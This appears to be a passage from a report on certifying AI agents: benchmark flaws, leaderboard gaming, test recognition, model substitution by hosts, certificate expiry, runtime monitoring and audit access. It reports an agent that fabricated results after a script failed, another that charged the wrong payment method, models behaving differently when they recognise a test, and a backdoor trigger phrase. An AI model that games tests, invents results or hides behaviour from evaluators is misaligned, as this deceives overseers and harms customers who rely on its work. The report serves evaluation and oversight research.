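Comparing a product with a reference cancels only some of the judge's error. MLCommons has published error rates for the judge in its draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. That judge passed 17.1% of unsafe replies and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Suppose that 2% of the reference's replies and 4% of a product's are really unsafe, so the product should get a Fair. With those error rates, the judge would flag 30.8% of the reference's replies and 31.8% of the product's, a ratio of 1.03, and the product would get a Good. The judge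 probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary replies than on jailbreaks, but any false alarms will bring the ratio closer to 1.

In the draft jailbreak test, 35 of 39 text models got lower grades under attack than without it. The results are useful to researchers but of little use to buyers, because MLCommons published them without the vendors' names.

### Comparable tests and realistic ones

AILuminate can compare vendors because every model receives the same kind of artificial, single-message prompt. But these prompts are unlike real use, so a bank can't learn from the results how an agent handles a long case in the bank's own software.

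Hsu and colleagues deal with this trade-off by separating the two kinds of evidence. A bank's ordinary Profile rests on tests in the bank's own environment, which are realistic but not comparable with another bank's. A Profile gets a separate Benchmarked flag if an independent assessor runs the agent in a shared environment on a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time, with the same tools, data and scoring for every agent. The flag adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in production and doesn't raise the level of the rest of the evidence.

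Suppose the shared environment has ten well-documented tools and clean customer records, while a bank's case system is 20 years old and full of duplicates. Vendor A may beat vendor B on the benchmark but do worse at the bank. The draft therefore requires each result to be reported with a description of how the test setting differed from the real one. A buyer could use the benchmark to cut five vendors to two, then try both on a copy of its own system. McGregor and colleagues recommend using the ladder in much the same way.

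No Benchmarked Profile exists yet. Hsu and colleagues leave the shared environment to the last of their five phases and expect it to be the most expensive. They also haven't settled exactly what a bank would submit to it. If the submission leaves out the bank's permission gate, the benchmark tests a less safe system than the one in use, but including the gate would mean rebuilding part of the bank there.

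### Do crash-test ratings predict injuries?

Car safety ratings suggest that an artificial test can still be useful. Organisations such as Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US crash new cars under fixed conditions, although real crashes vary in speed, angle and the size of the people involved. They measure the forces on dummies and publish ratings that buyers can compare.

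Crash-test ratings do predict harm on the road. In 2010, Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall compared Euro NCAP stars with injuries in Swedish crashes between two cars. People in five-star cars had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than people in two-star cars, plus or minus 32 percentage points. The reduction was 23% for serious and fatal injuries together, and only 10% for all injuries. These results suggest that the ratings predict fatal injuries better than less severe ones, though the margin of error is wide. The IIHS found that drivers of cars it rated good in its frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated poor.

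Carmakers also design for the test. In 2012 the IIHS started crashing cars into a barrier with only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and the ratings rose. Four years later the IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with top driver-side ratings, and only one performed as well. The rating had been accurate for drivers, but passengers had no way of knowing that it didn't apply to them.

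AI benchmarks have not been checked against real outcomes. Crash researchers have police and hospital records of many thousands of accidents, including the make of car in each. Nobody keeps comparable records for AI agents, and Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which measures in a Profile best predict real incidents. Agents' tasks also vary far more than car crashes do.

### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

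A buyer should check that a benchmark's answers are right before asking whether its scores predict anything. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. If each error made a correct agent fail, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full set.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. All its changes to the database are correct, but it fails because the answer key requires the text "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer just cancelled.

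Errors can also make an agent look better than it is. According to *Veritas* (2026), the reference solution for 24 of the airline tasks in τ²-bench makes no change to the database. (These may not be the same 24 tasks that had errors in τ-bench.) Such tasks are reasonable in principle, since an agent should refuse a refund that the airline's policy forbids, but an agent that refused every request would also leave the database in the right state.

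Fixing these mistakes can change scores substantially. Terminal-Bench tests whether agents can complete technical jobs by typing commands, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports pass rates before and after the benchmark's maintainers fixed a batch of tasks. On one programming task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. On another task, it fell from 53% to 37% because a faulty setup had let the scoring software accept wrong output. Across 24 repaired tasks, the average rose from 39% to 51%. A buyer comparing one vendor's score on the old version with another's on the new one could easily have picked the worse agent.

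SWE-bench Verified, on which Anthropic reported its Claude 4 scores, has similar faults. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026, choosing those that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions. *Veritas* also reports that the verdicts on two of the benchmark's problems changed when the tests ran again.

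Careful review would catch many such errors before release. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customers in various moods, software replayed the solutions to confirm that they worked. People then checked all 580 new tasks by hand and found that 101, more than one in six, still needed correcting.

This weakens the claim in the ladder that research benchmarks are at least good for showing what agents can't do. Some of the airline failures in the first results may have been due to errors in the answer key.

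### Leaks, retries and cheating

An agent that answered $1,628 in the example above would pass. It might have misread the question, or its developer might have trained it on the answers. Benchmarks leak easily because researchers post them on the internet, where developers collect training data. OpenAI's audit found that the training data of leading models included some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. A leaked task measures memory, and scores on it rise without the product getting better for customers, whose problems are not in the benchmark.

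Vendors can also inflate a score by choosing which result to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live site also produced gains, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

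Testing several versions and publishing only the best score is like retaking a certification test until the agent passes. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 15 points above the true value. A leaderboard can prevent this inflation by publishing every score or by limiting each vendor to one attempt.

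Agents can cheat without help from the vendor. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a review of agents' logs. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce published research by running its code, one agent couldn't get a script to work, so it edited the file and typed in made-up results. In the airline tasks, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. An average score would not show either problem.

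Scoring software often accepts defective solutions. *Veritas* altered the reference solutions for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks, for instance by removing steps, and the official tests still accepted 44 of 133 altered versions.

Once evaluators find cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 20. Its score is 80% if the cheated tasks count as passes, 60% if they count as failures, and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. METR had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published three values for the length of task the model could handle, depending on how cheating was treated, and didn't consider the figures robust. For a certificate, 60% is the right figure, because a customer gets nothing from the 20 tasks the agent cheated on. The certificate should also report the cheating, because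 a customer can deal with an agent that admits failure but may not notice one that invents a result.

### When the product recognises the test

A test can have correct answers, no leaks and honest scoring, and still mislead if the product behaves differently while being tested. In the best-known case, Volkswagen's diesel cars for years met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, where a car runs through a fixed driving cycle on rollers. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

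Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in late 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars on the road and found that they still emitted too much. US regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesels without an explanation. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software turned the emission controls fully on only when it detected a test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

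European regulators had been planning road tests since before the scandal, and made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. Each car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions as it is driven in town, in the country and on motorways. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, later 1.43 times, to allow for harder conditions and less precise equipment. Regulators kept the laboratory test because it is repeatable and allows fair comparison, and they use the road test to check that its results hold outside the laboratory.

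AI models can often recognise tests too, and larger models are better at it, according to the review of research in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). One research group trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment, because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator didn't trust its own results.

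Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. In another study, the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. These results may be compatible, because a model might suppress covert actions when it suspects a test but has little reason to change its answer to an ordinary question.

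Removing a model's remark that it is being tested also doesn't stop it from recognizing the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that some layers of every model it examined distinguished testing from real use. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model hasn't detected a test just because it never mentions it.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect the test, but a language model can behave differently in tests without anyone having designed it to. Developers reward good behaviour in training exercises that look like tests, and they train models on much published material about AI evaluations. Either could teach a model to behave better when a situation resembles a test. An assessor then has no hidden code to find, and the vendor may sincerely believe the laboratory result. Heavy fines deterred other carmakers from cheating deliberately, but they would do much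 less to prevent an effect the vendor doesn't know about.

Certifiers can find such a gap, whether or not anyone intended it, by measuring the same thing in two places. The university researchers found it this way without knowing about the software.

### Keeping the results honest

Hidden test sets are the most common remedy, and they make training on the answers much harder. If a benchmark publishes half its prompts, as AILuminate does, testers can also look for vendors whose scores are much better on the public half than on the private one. But a vendor that runs the model on its own servers receives each hidden prompt during the test and could keep a copy. This is one reason to replace the prompts regularly. New prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers need to carry some over from each round to the next to compare results fairly.

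Keeping tasks secret also makes their errors harder to find. Researchers could find the errors in τ-bench because its tasks were public. A wrong answer key in a hidden set might lower a good vendor's score for years. A certifier could reduce this risk by letting a few independent reviewers see the hidden tasks, and by letting vendors appeal against particular failures once the task is no longer in use.

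Tests built from real requests are harder for a model to recognise than tasks that a researcher made up, and closer to the work a buyer cares about. But real requests are hard to get. *AILuminate* ruled out using them for the hazards it covers, partly because of users' privacy. For an agent, the tester also has to rebuild the accounts and files that existed when each request came in, and a careless reconstruction, with placeholder names or an empty inbox, could show the model that it is being tested.

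Comparing laboratory results with field data is the nearest equivalent of the road test. A bank might find that an agent mishandles 1% of alerts in the laboratory, then have experts check a random sample of the agent's real work. To have a good chance of noticing that the agent mishandles 2% of real alerts, the bank would need about 2,300 cases from each setting. Banks could pool their reviews to reach that number. A gap between the two rates would show that the laboratory figure was unsafe to rely on, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had recognised the test, since real alerts may be harder.

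Someone can also score the benchmarks themselves. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, introduced BenchRisk, which examines how likely a benchmark is to mislead its users. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can fail, along with 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity s between 0 and 1, and BenchRisk assumes that it will happen unless the benchmark's developers have done something about it. A precaution that cuts the likelihood by a fraction m_l and the severity by a fraction m_s earns

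$$\text{risk removed} = s - s(1-m_s)(1-m_l)$$

For example, vendors may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their products to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood of this failure from 1 to 0.3, so it scores 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, an older language test that anyone can download, scores no points for this failure.

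The scores run from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions and are lowest for longevity, meaning how long a benchmark stays trustworthy. AILuminate scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored 28 or lower. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to the academic custom of publishing data, which journals and conferences encourage.

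A buyer should treat these scores as a checklist, not a measurement. Experts estimated the severities and the value of each precaution, and when five of them separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Future versions will take developers' word for the precautions they have adopted. BenchRisk also has a conflict of interest, because it shares at least one author with AILuminate, which came first overall. According to MLCommons' *Resources*, an earlier version of the method grew out of work with members of MLCommons' working group.

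BenchRisk isn't yet ready for agent benchmarks, either. Three of the 26 benchmarks used simulators, but McGregor and colleagues left failures specific to simulators off their list. Most agent benchmarks depend on a simulated customer, shop or computer, so the list omits failures in the part of the test most likely to differ from real use. BenchRisk also doesn't test whether products with better scores go on to do less harm, which the Swedish researchers did test for cars.

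## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

A test result describes the system the assessor tested, and AI systems rarely stay the same for long. The vendor may replace the model a week later, or the customer may connect the agent to another database. Hsu and colleagues warn that such changes can cause an agent to exceed its limits without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

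| What changes | Who changes it | How the deploying organisation might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | AI developer or vendor | Release notes, if the vendor passes them on |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Vendor or deployer | Version history, for the deployer's own instructions |
| Tools | Vendor, or the company that runs the tool | Often only when a call fails |
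| Permissions | The deployer's IT staff | Access records |
| Documents and data the agent retrieves | The deployer's staff, every day | Few people would think of this as a change |
| Hosting provider or its settings | Vendor or host | Usually by testing for it |
| Users and what they ask | Nobody in particular | Complaints, or reading a sample of conversations |

Changes in users' behaviour are easy to overlook because they happen gradually. For instance, customers may learn that an agent gives refunds more readily to people who threaten to close their accounts. The model, tools and permissions would still match the certificate, but the agent would be receiving requests unlike those in the test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes workshops where one participant called this "interpretive drift" and asked how to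 document it.

### One name, different behaviour

Most companies use large models that someone else runs, and their software requests a model by name through a programming interface (API). The model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 got better at the same task.

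Those models are long obsolete. A system's behaviour can also change when its model doesn't. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a routing fault had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made some answers worse. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests to that model.

A host may also switch models on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives two motives: saving money with a cheaper model and relieving an overloaded service with a less busy one. Hosts can also quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less hardware. The customer sees only text, and any single answer may look normal.

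Auditors can check whether a host has switched models by comparing many of its answers with those of a genuine copy. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) run the copy on their own machines and test statistically whether the two behave alike. Their queries avoid obvious patterns, so a dishonest host can't easily recognise the audit and send it to the real model. With a limited number of queries, the test detected quantised, fine-tuned and replaced models better than earlier methods did. But the auditor needs a copy of the model, so the test can't be used on most commercial models.

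*KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller's service with the developer's official API, using the limits of what each model knows as a fingerprint. In experiments on 16 services, this method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. By the failure-free formula, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, which is high for a test used to accuse a reseller of fraud.

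A host that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts also alter a model's output, through settings such as temperature or a default system prompt. These settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas occasional substitution produces a few answers that the genuine model would be unlikely to give, so the method looks for those.

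These papers measure how well auditors can detect substitution, but not how often hosts substitute. *KBF* cites two studies that found deceptive or malicious intermediaries, but for a buyer who deals directly with a large developer, ordinary updates are probably a bigger risk. The methods help much less with updates, because once the official service changes, there may be no genuine copy to compare it with unless the certifier kept the answers from the day of the test.

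### Hosts that serve the same Kimi model

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models so that anyone can host them. It worried that customers were choosing hosts by price and speed and overlooking differences in accuracy, so it released the K2 Vendor Verifier. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the hosted model calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's service does, and whether each tool call follows the required format.

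Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster service made 1,984, and Fireworks, a US host, made 1,703. Every call was correctly formatted, so a format check alone would have missed that Fireworks' version made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's standard service. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap of 255 calls, because the full set has about 4,000 prompts, going by EvalScope's figures. The counts don't show whether customers were worse off. Some of the missing calls may have been unnecessary, or some requests may have failed for other reasons.

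Even a small difference in setup can matter. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, traces Kimi K2's problems with tool calls partly to its chat template, the file that arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads. It advises using only copies of the model with an updated template.

Moonshot has since added tests of images, long answers and coding. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that short benchmarks can hide the damage done by quantising. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can check their software before release, and it plans a public leaderboard. The company also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades, but outsiders can rerun most of the tests.

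A certificate that named only "Kimi K2 Thinking" would cover services whose behaviour differs measurably, so the certificate should also name the host and the serving software, as an Agent Reliability Profile would.

### Expiry dates, triggers and pre-approved changes

The simplest way to deal with change is to give the certificate an expiry date, which works even if nobody notices the change. But if an assessor tests an agent in March and the vendor replaces its model in April, a one-year certificate will be out of date for eleven of its twelve months. A shorter period between tests narrows this gap but costs more. AIUC-1, for example, schedules retests while its certificate is in force.

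A certificate can also lapse when a listed event occurs. In the draft by Hsu and colleagues, each Profile includes a machine-readable list of changes that void it or require partial retesting. An institution would ordinarily lose its Profile if it moved the agent into a new domain, added a more consequential class of action, removed a critical control, changed the agent's owner or access, or let agents delegate to each other in new ways. A change to the model or the software around it would also void the Profile if the change "can alter tested behavior".

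That last condition is the hardest to apply, because nobody can tell whether a new model alters tested behaviour without testing it. A cautious bank would treat all updates as voiding the Profile, while a less cautious one might decide that none of them do.

Both worked examples in the draft also expire after a month if nothing voids them sooner, which limits the harm from unnoticed changes. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues suggest a variant in which every Profile lapses after a set number of days unless somebody reasserts or revalidates it. Reasserting a Profile would take little effort, but it might involve no more than the same person signing the same form again.

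The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a third approach for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers generally need a new submission for each significant modification, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Under a predetermined change control plan, however, the FDA authorises certain future changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

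FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and what results the update must achieve. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

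A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might have a plan that allows it to retrain the software for new makes of scanner, provided the software still detects at least 92% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training. If the retrained version detects only 90%, the company can't release it under the plan. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan, because planned changes have to keep the device within its intended use. A promise to "improve the model" would be too vague to include, since the FDA couldn't check it. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission for significant changes.

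This works well for a manufacturer that trains its own model and knows roughly what it will change next. The vendor of an AI agent often buys its model from a developer, whose next version may arrive at short notice and differ in undocumented ways. A plan could still let the vendor adopt a new version that passes agreed tests. But those tests would have to cover more than the intended change, because training can also alter unrelated behaviour, as it did in the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o.

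### A new model under a certified agent

Suppose an online shop uses a certified agent to handle refund requests. The assessor ran 300 tests without a wrongful refund, enough to rule out a rate above 1%, and the certificate took effect on 1 March. On 10 June, the vendor switches to a newer model that gives in more easily when customers insist, and the agent starts granting wrongful refunds on 3% of requests.

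| | One-year certificate | Change-triggered certificate | Certificate with a change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice the update | Nobody, until renewal | The vendor, which must tell the certifier and the shop | The vendor, before release |
| What someone retests | Everything, by next March | Whatever the list requires for a new model, perhaps everything | The tests named in the plan |
| What the shop knows meanwhile | Only that the certificate is still in force | That the certificate no longer applies | That the update passed the agreed tests, or that the old model is still in use |

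With the one-year certificate, the new model could run for almost nine months before anyone had to test it. If the shop gets 200 requests a day and the old rate was 1%, it would pay about 1,050 extra wrongful refunds in that time.

The change-triggered certificate lapses on the day of the update if the vendor reports it. The shop must then switch the agent off, run it without a certificate, or return to the old model if the developer still offers it. Customers won't like any of these options, so the vendor has a reason to call the update minor or not report it. A better contract would require notice before the switch and keep the old model running until the new one passes.

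Under the change plan, the vendor tests the new model on 300 fresh refund requests before releasing it. A model that fails 3% of the time has about one chance in 9,000 of passing, so the vendor would almost certainly have to keep the old one. But if the new model also tended to reveal other customers' addresses, and the plan tested only refunds, this fault could go unnoticed. The plan should also limit how many times the vendor can attempt the test.

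Triggers and plans both fail if the developer changes the model without telling the vendor. The shop could check for this by sending 50 varied test requests a day to a copy of its system. Over two weeks, it would expect about 21 wrongful refunds from the new model, compared with seven from a model at the 1% limit, which is a large enough difference to notice.

A sensible scheme would probably use all three designs. A plan could cover routine updates, triggers could cover larger changes, and an expiry date could cover changes that nobody reported.

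### Monitoring after release

Between tests, certifiers can learn about problems from incident reports, which take few resources to collect and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. If one shop reports wrongful refunds after an update, the certifier can warn every other customer on the same version. But companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and Rao and colleagues note that each public incident database uses its own criteria. Certifiers also need to know how much people use the system, because ten reports from a million conversations would be a far better record than ten from a thousand.

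Runtime logs, which record what an agent does as it works, can reveal problems that nobody has reported. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for controlling and recording agents' actions. MAS developed it with banks and technology companies.

SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the agent first submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system then confirms that the agent is registered, checks the action against the institution's rules, and selects one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. It adds each decision to a log designed to expose tampering. Treblle,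 which sells software for monitoring APIs, quotes SAFR's requirement that the log also include the rules applied and the time each stage took.

Such a log would be useful evidence for a certifier. If the checkpoint denied 2 of every 10,000 payments by an agent in May and 30 of 10,000 in June, after a model update, the certifier would have good reason to retest the agent, even if the checkpoint had prevented any loss. Hsu and colleagues want to use runtime records this way, both to support a Profile and to trigger its withdrawal.

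However, the log can't show whether an approved refund was deserved. The agent's stated reason may be wrong, and an action that bypasses the checkpoint may leave no entry. SAFR is also voluntary, and Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

Tan (2026), in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, reported in October that MAS had released an open-source implementation of SAFR for companies to experiment with. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, MAS announced a "know your agent" protocol that would tell a bank whom a customer's agent represents, what the agent may do, and something about its origins and reliability. An up-to-date certificate could supply the information on reliability.

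Rao and colleagues describe how much harder monitoring is in general. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants. To detect drift, an organisation needs a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for taking action, but workshop participants were unsure how to set these. It also needs to know the right answers, which in live use often arrive late or not at all. The shop, for example, might discover only months later which refund claims were fraudulent.

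The evidence is also often scattered. The developer, the host and the shop may each hold part of the log, and privacy commitments may prevent them from sharing it. User feedback is a poor substitute, since one participant expected automated surveys to draw replies mainly from unhappy users. Participants also asked who should monitor the system and who should fix any problems found, but the workshops did not settle either question.

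The NIST report collects practitioners' views and doesn't test any solutions. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, so monitoring tools may have improved since. Better tools would help with scattered logs, but not in cases where nobody yet knows the right answer.

### How much to retest

There is no tested rule for deciding which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open research question, and Rao and colleagues found much the same question in the monitoring literature.

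After some changes, engineers can work out what to retest. Removing an agent's permission to edit customer records can't give it a new way to move money, so an assessor could retest the tasks that used the permission and skip the payment tests. An assessor can't narrow the retesting this way for a new model, because nobody can trace which of its behaviours a round of training has affected.

Full retesting after every change could easily cost more than the product earns. At $50,000 per assessment, the figure used earlier for the alert-triage agent, monthly retests would cost $600,000 a year for one deployment, and retests after unscheduled changes would add to this. Hsu and colleagues expect Profiles that a bank compiles or tests itself to be much cheaper, but these wouldn't give a buyer independent evidence.

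If a partial retest cost $5,000, the monthly schedule would cost $60,000 a year. This would be good value only if the smaller set of tests reliably detected serious problems. Certifiers could check this by running both the full set and the smaller one after every change to a group of agents. If 40 updates caused six serious problems and the smaller set detected all six, it could still miss almost 40% of such problems by the failure-free formula. Certifiers would need results from hundreds of updates, which they could probably get only by pooling their records.

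## Who does the testing, with what access, and who pays

When a bank tests its own agent, its customers and regulators have to trust the bank's account of the results. Hiring an outsider helps only if the outsider can see enough of the system to find its faults and has no reason to keep quiet about them.

### Three levels of evidence about a deployment

Hsu and colleagues grade the evidence behind an Agent Reliability Profile mainly by who produced it.

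| Level | Who does what | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Asserted | The institution compiles its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent. | This is what the institution believes it has deployed |
| 2 Validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment | The institution found no critical control failure under the conditions it tested |
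| 3 Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report | Somebody other than the institution found the same |

Level 1 can catch problems before anyone runs a test. If a bank's policy gives its alert-triage agent read-only access but the agent's credentials allow it to write, comparing the two will reveal the conflict. At level 2, the bank tests the credentials to find out what they permit. Level 3 changes only who runs the tests. This makes the levels easy to compare, but if the scenarios are weak, the assessor will miss whatever the bank missed.

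A bank may have stronger evidence for some parts of its claim than for others, so each of the four axes gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

$$L_{\text{headline}} = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}$$

Here T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A the classes of action and C the control envelope. Suppose an assessor has verified the agent's domain and its permitted actions (level 3 for both), the bank has tested the controls itself (level 2), and it merely asserts that analysts approve every recommendation (level 1). The headline is level 1, the lowest of the four. An average of 2.25 would hide that nobody had tested the human check. Because raising any of the other levels wouldn't change the headline, the Profile also shows all four.

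The autonomy tier is the hardest part to verify independently. Only the bank's approval logs show whether its analysts read what they approve, so even a level 3 assessor depends on the bank's own records. The assessor can reduce this dependence by extracting the logs directly and planting the test errors itself.

### Four levels for the companies that build the models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies, specifically those that develop the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI developers, helped to produce the scale.

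| Level | Typical audit | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months testing one system, mostly through its API | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with partial access to model internals, internal records and staff | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
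| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, including unannounced inspections and tests of hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say there is "very high uncertainty" about these costs. In January they thought developers could reach AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 by about mid-2026, but that AAL-4 was infeasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. The report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work.

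One argument for auditing whole companies is that a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer may guard its public product well while its own staff use a more powerful version with broader permissions. It may also secure its API and leave the model's weights poorly protected, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

The two scales measure different things, so a high level on one implies nothing about the other. An assessor who verifies a bank's agent at level 3 may never see inside the model, because the bank has bought only the right to use it. An AAL-2 auditor may know the model well but not know what credentials the bank has given it. Ideally, a buyer would have both kinds of assessment. Neither scale grades safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards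 are very poor.

Several of the authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. It is less of a concern for their lists of what each level would miss, because pointing out those gaps does little to sell audits.

### What the assessor can see

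Suppose an assessor can only send requests to a coding agent and observe its responses, and sees no destructive command after 300 varied requests. The assessor may not know whether the model never generated one, a filter removed it, or the permission gate blocked it. If the vendor later loosens the filter, nobody can say whether the result still holds.

With black-box access, testers can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are far too many possible inputs to search, so testers mostly find the failures they already had in mind. With white-box access, to the model's weights and internal calculations, they can use software to work out which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that its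 developer suppressed comes back. "Outside-the-box" access gives testers information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

| What the assessor has | What it can establish | What it still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the agent misbehaves on the requests it tried | Which component prevented a failure, and often whether customers get the same version |
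| Logs and configuration as well | What the credentials allow, which model ran, how reviewers treated its proposals, what has gone wrong before | How the model would react to an unusual trigger, or what the logs leave out |
| Model internals and staff as well | How the model holds up under stronger attacks, whether suppressed abilities return, why managers accepted a known risk | That no serious fault remains, or that the vendor has disclosed every system |

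In the experiments on insecure code, a particular phrase set off one model's hostile answers. A tester limited to queries would have needed luck to find that phrase, but an assessor who could read the training data might have noticed that the insecure answers always followed it.

Assessors who can only query a model can still attack it effectively. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an openly available model, then tried them on the closed ones. Methods that rely on internal access are also still imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, an assessor checks whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers, but the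 classifiers may not be good enough to detect it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that every audit needs, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Even an assessor who studied a model's weights could miss that the host was running a quantised copy if they never queried the product.

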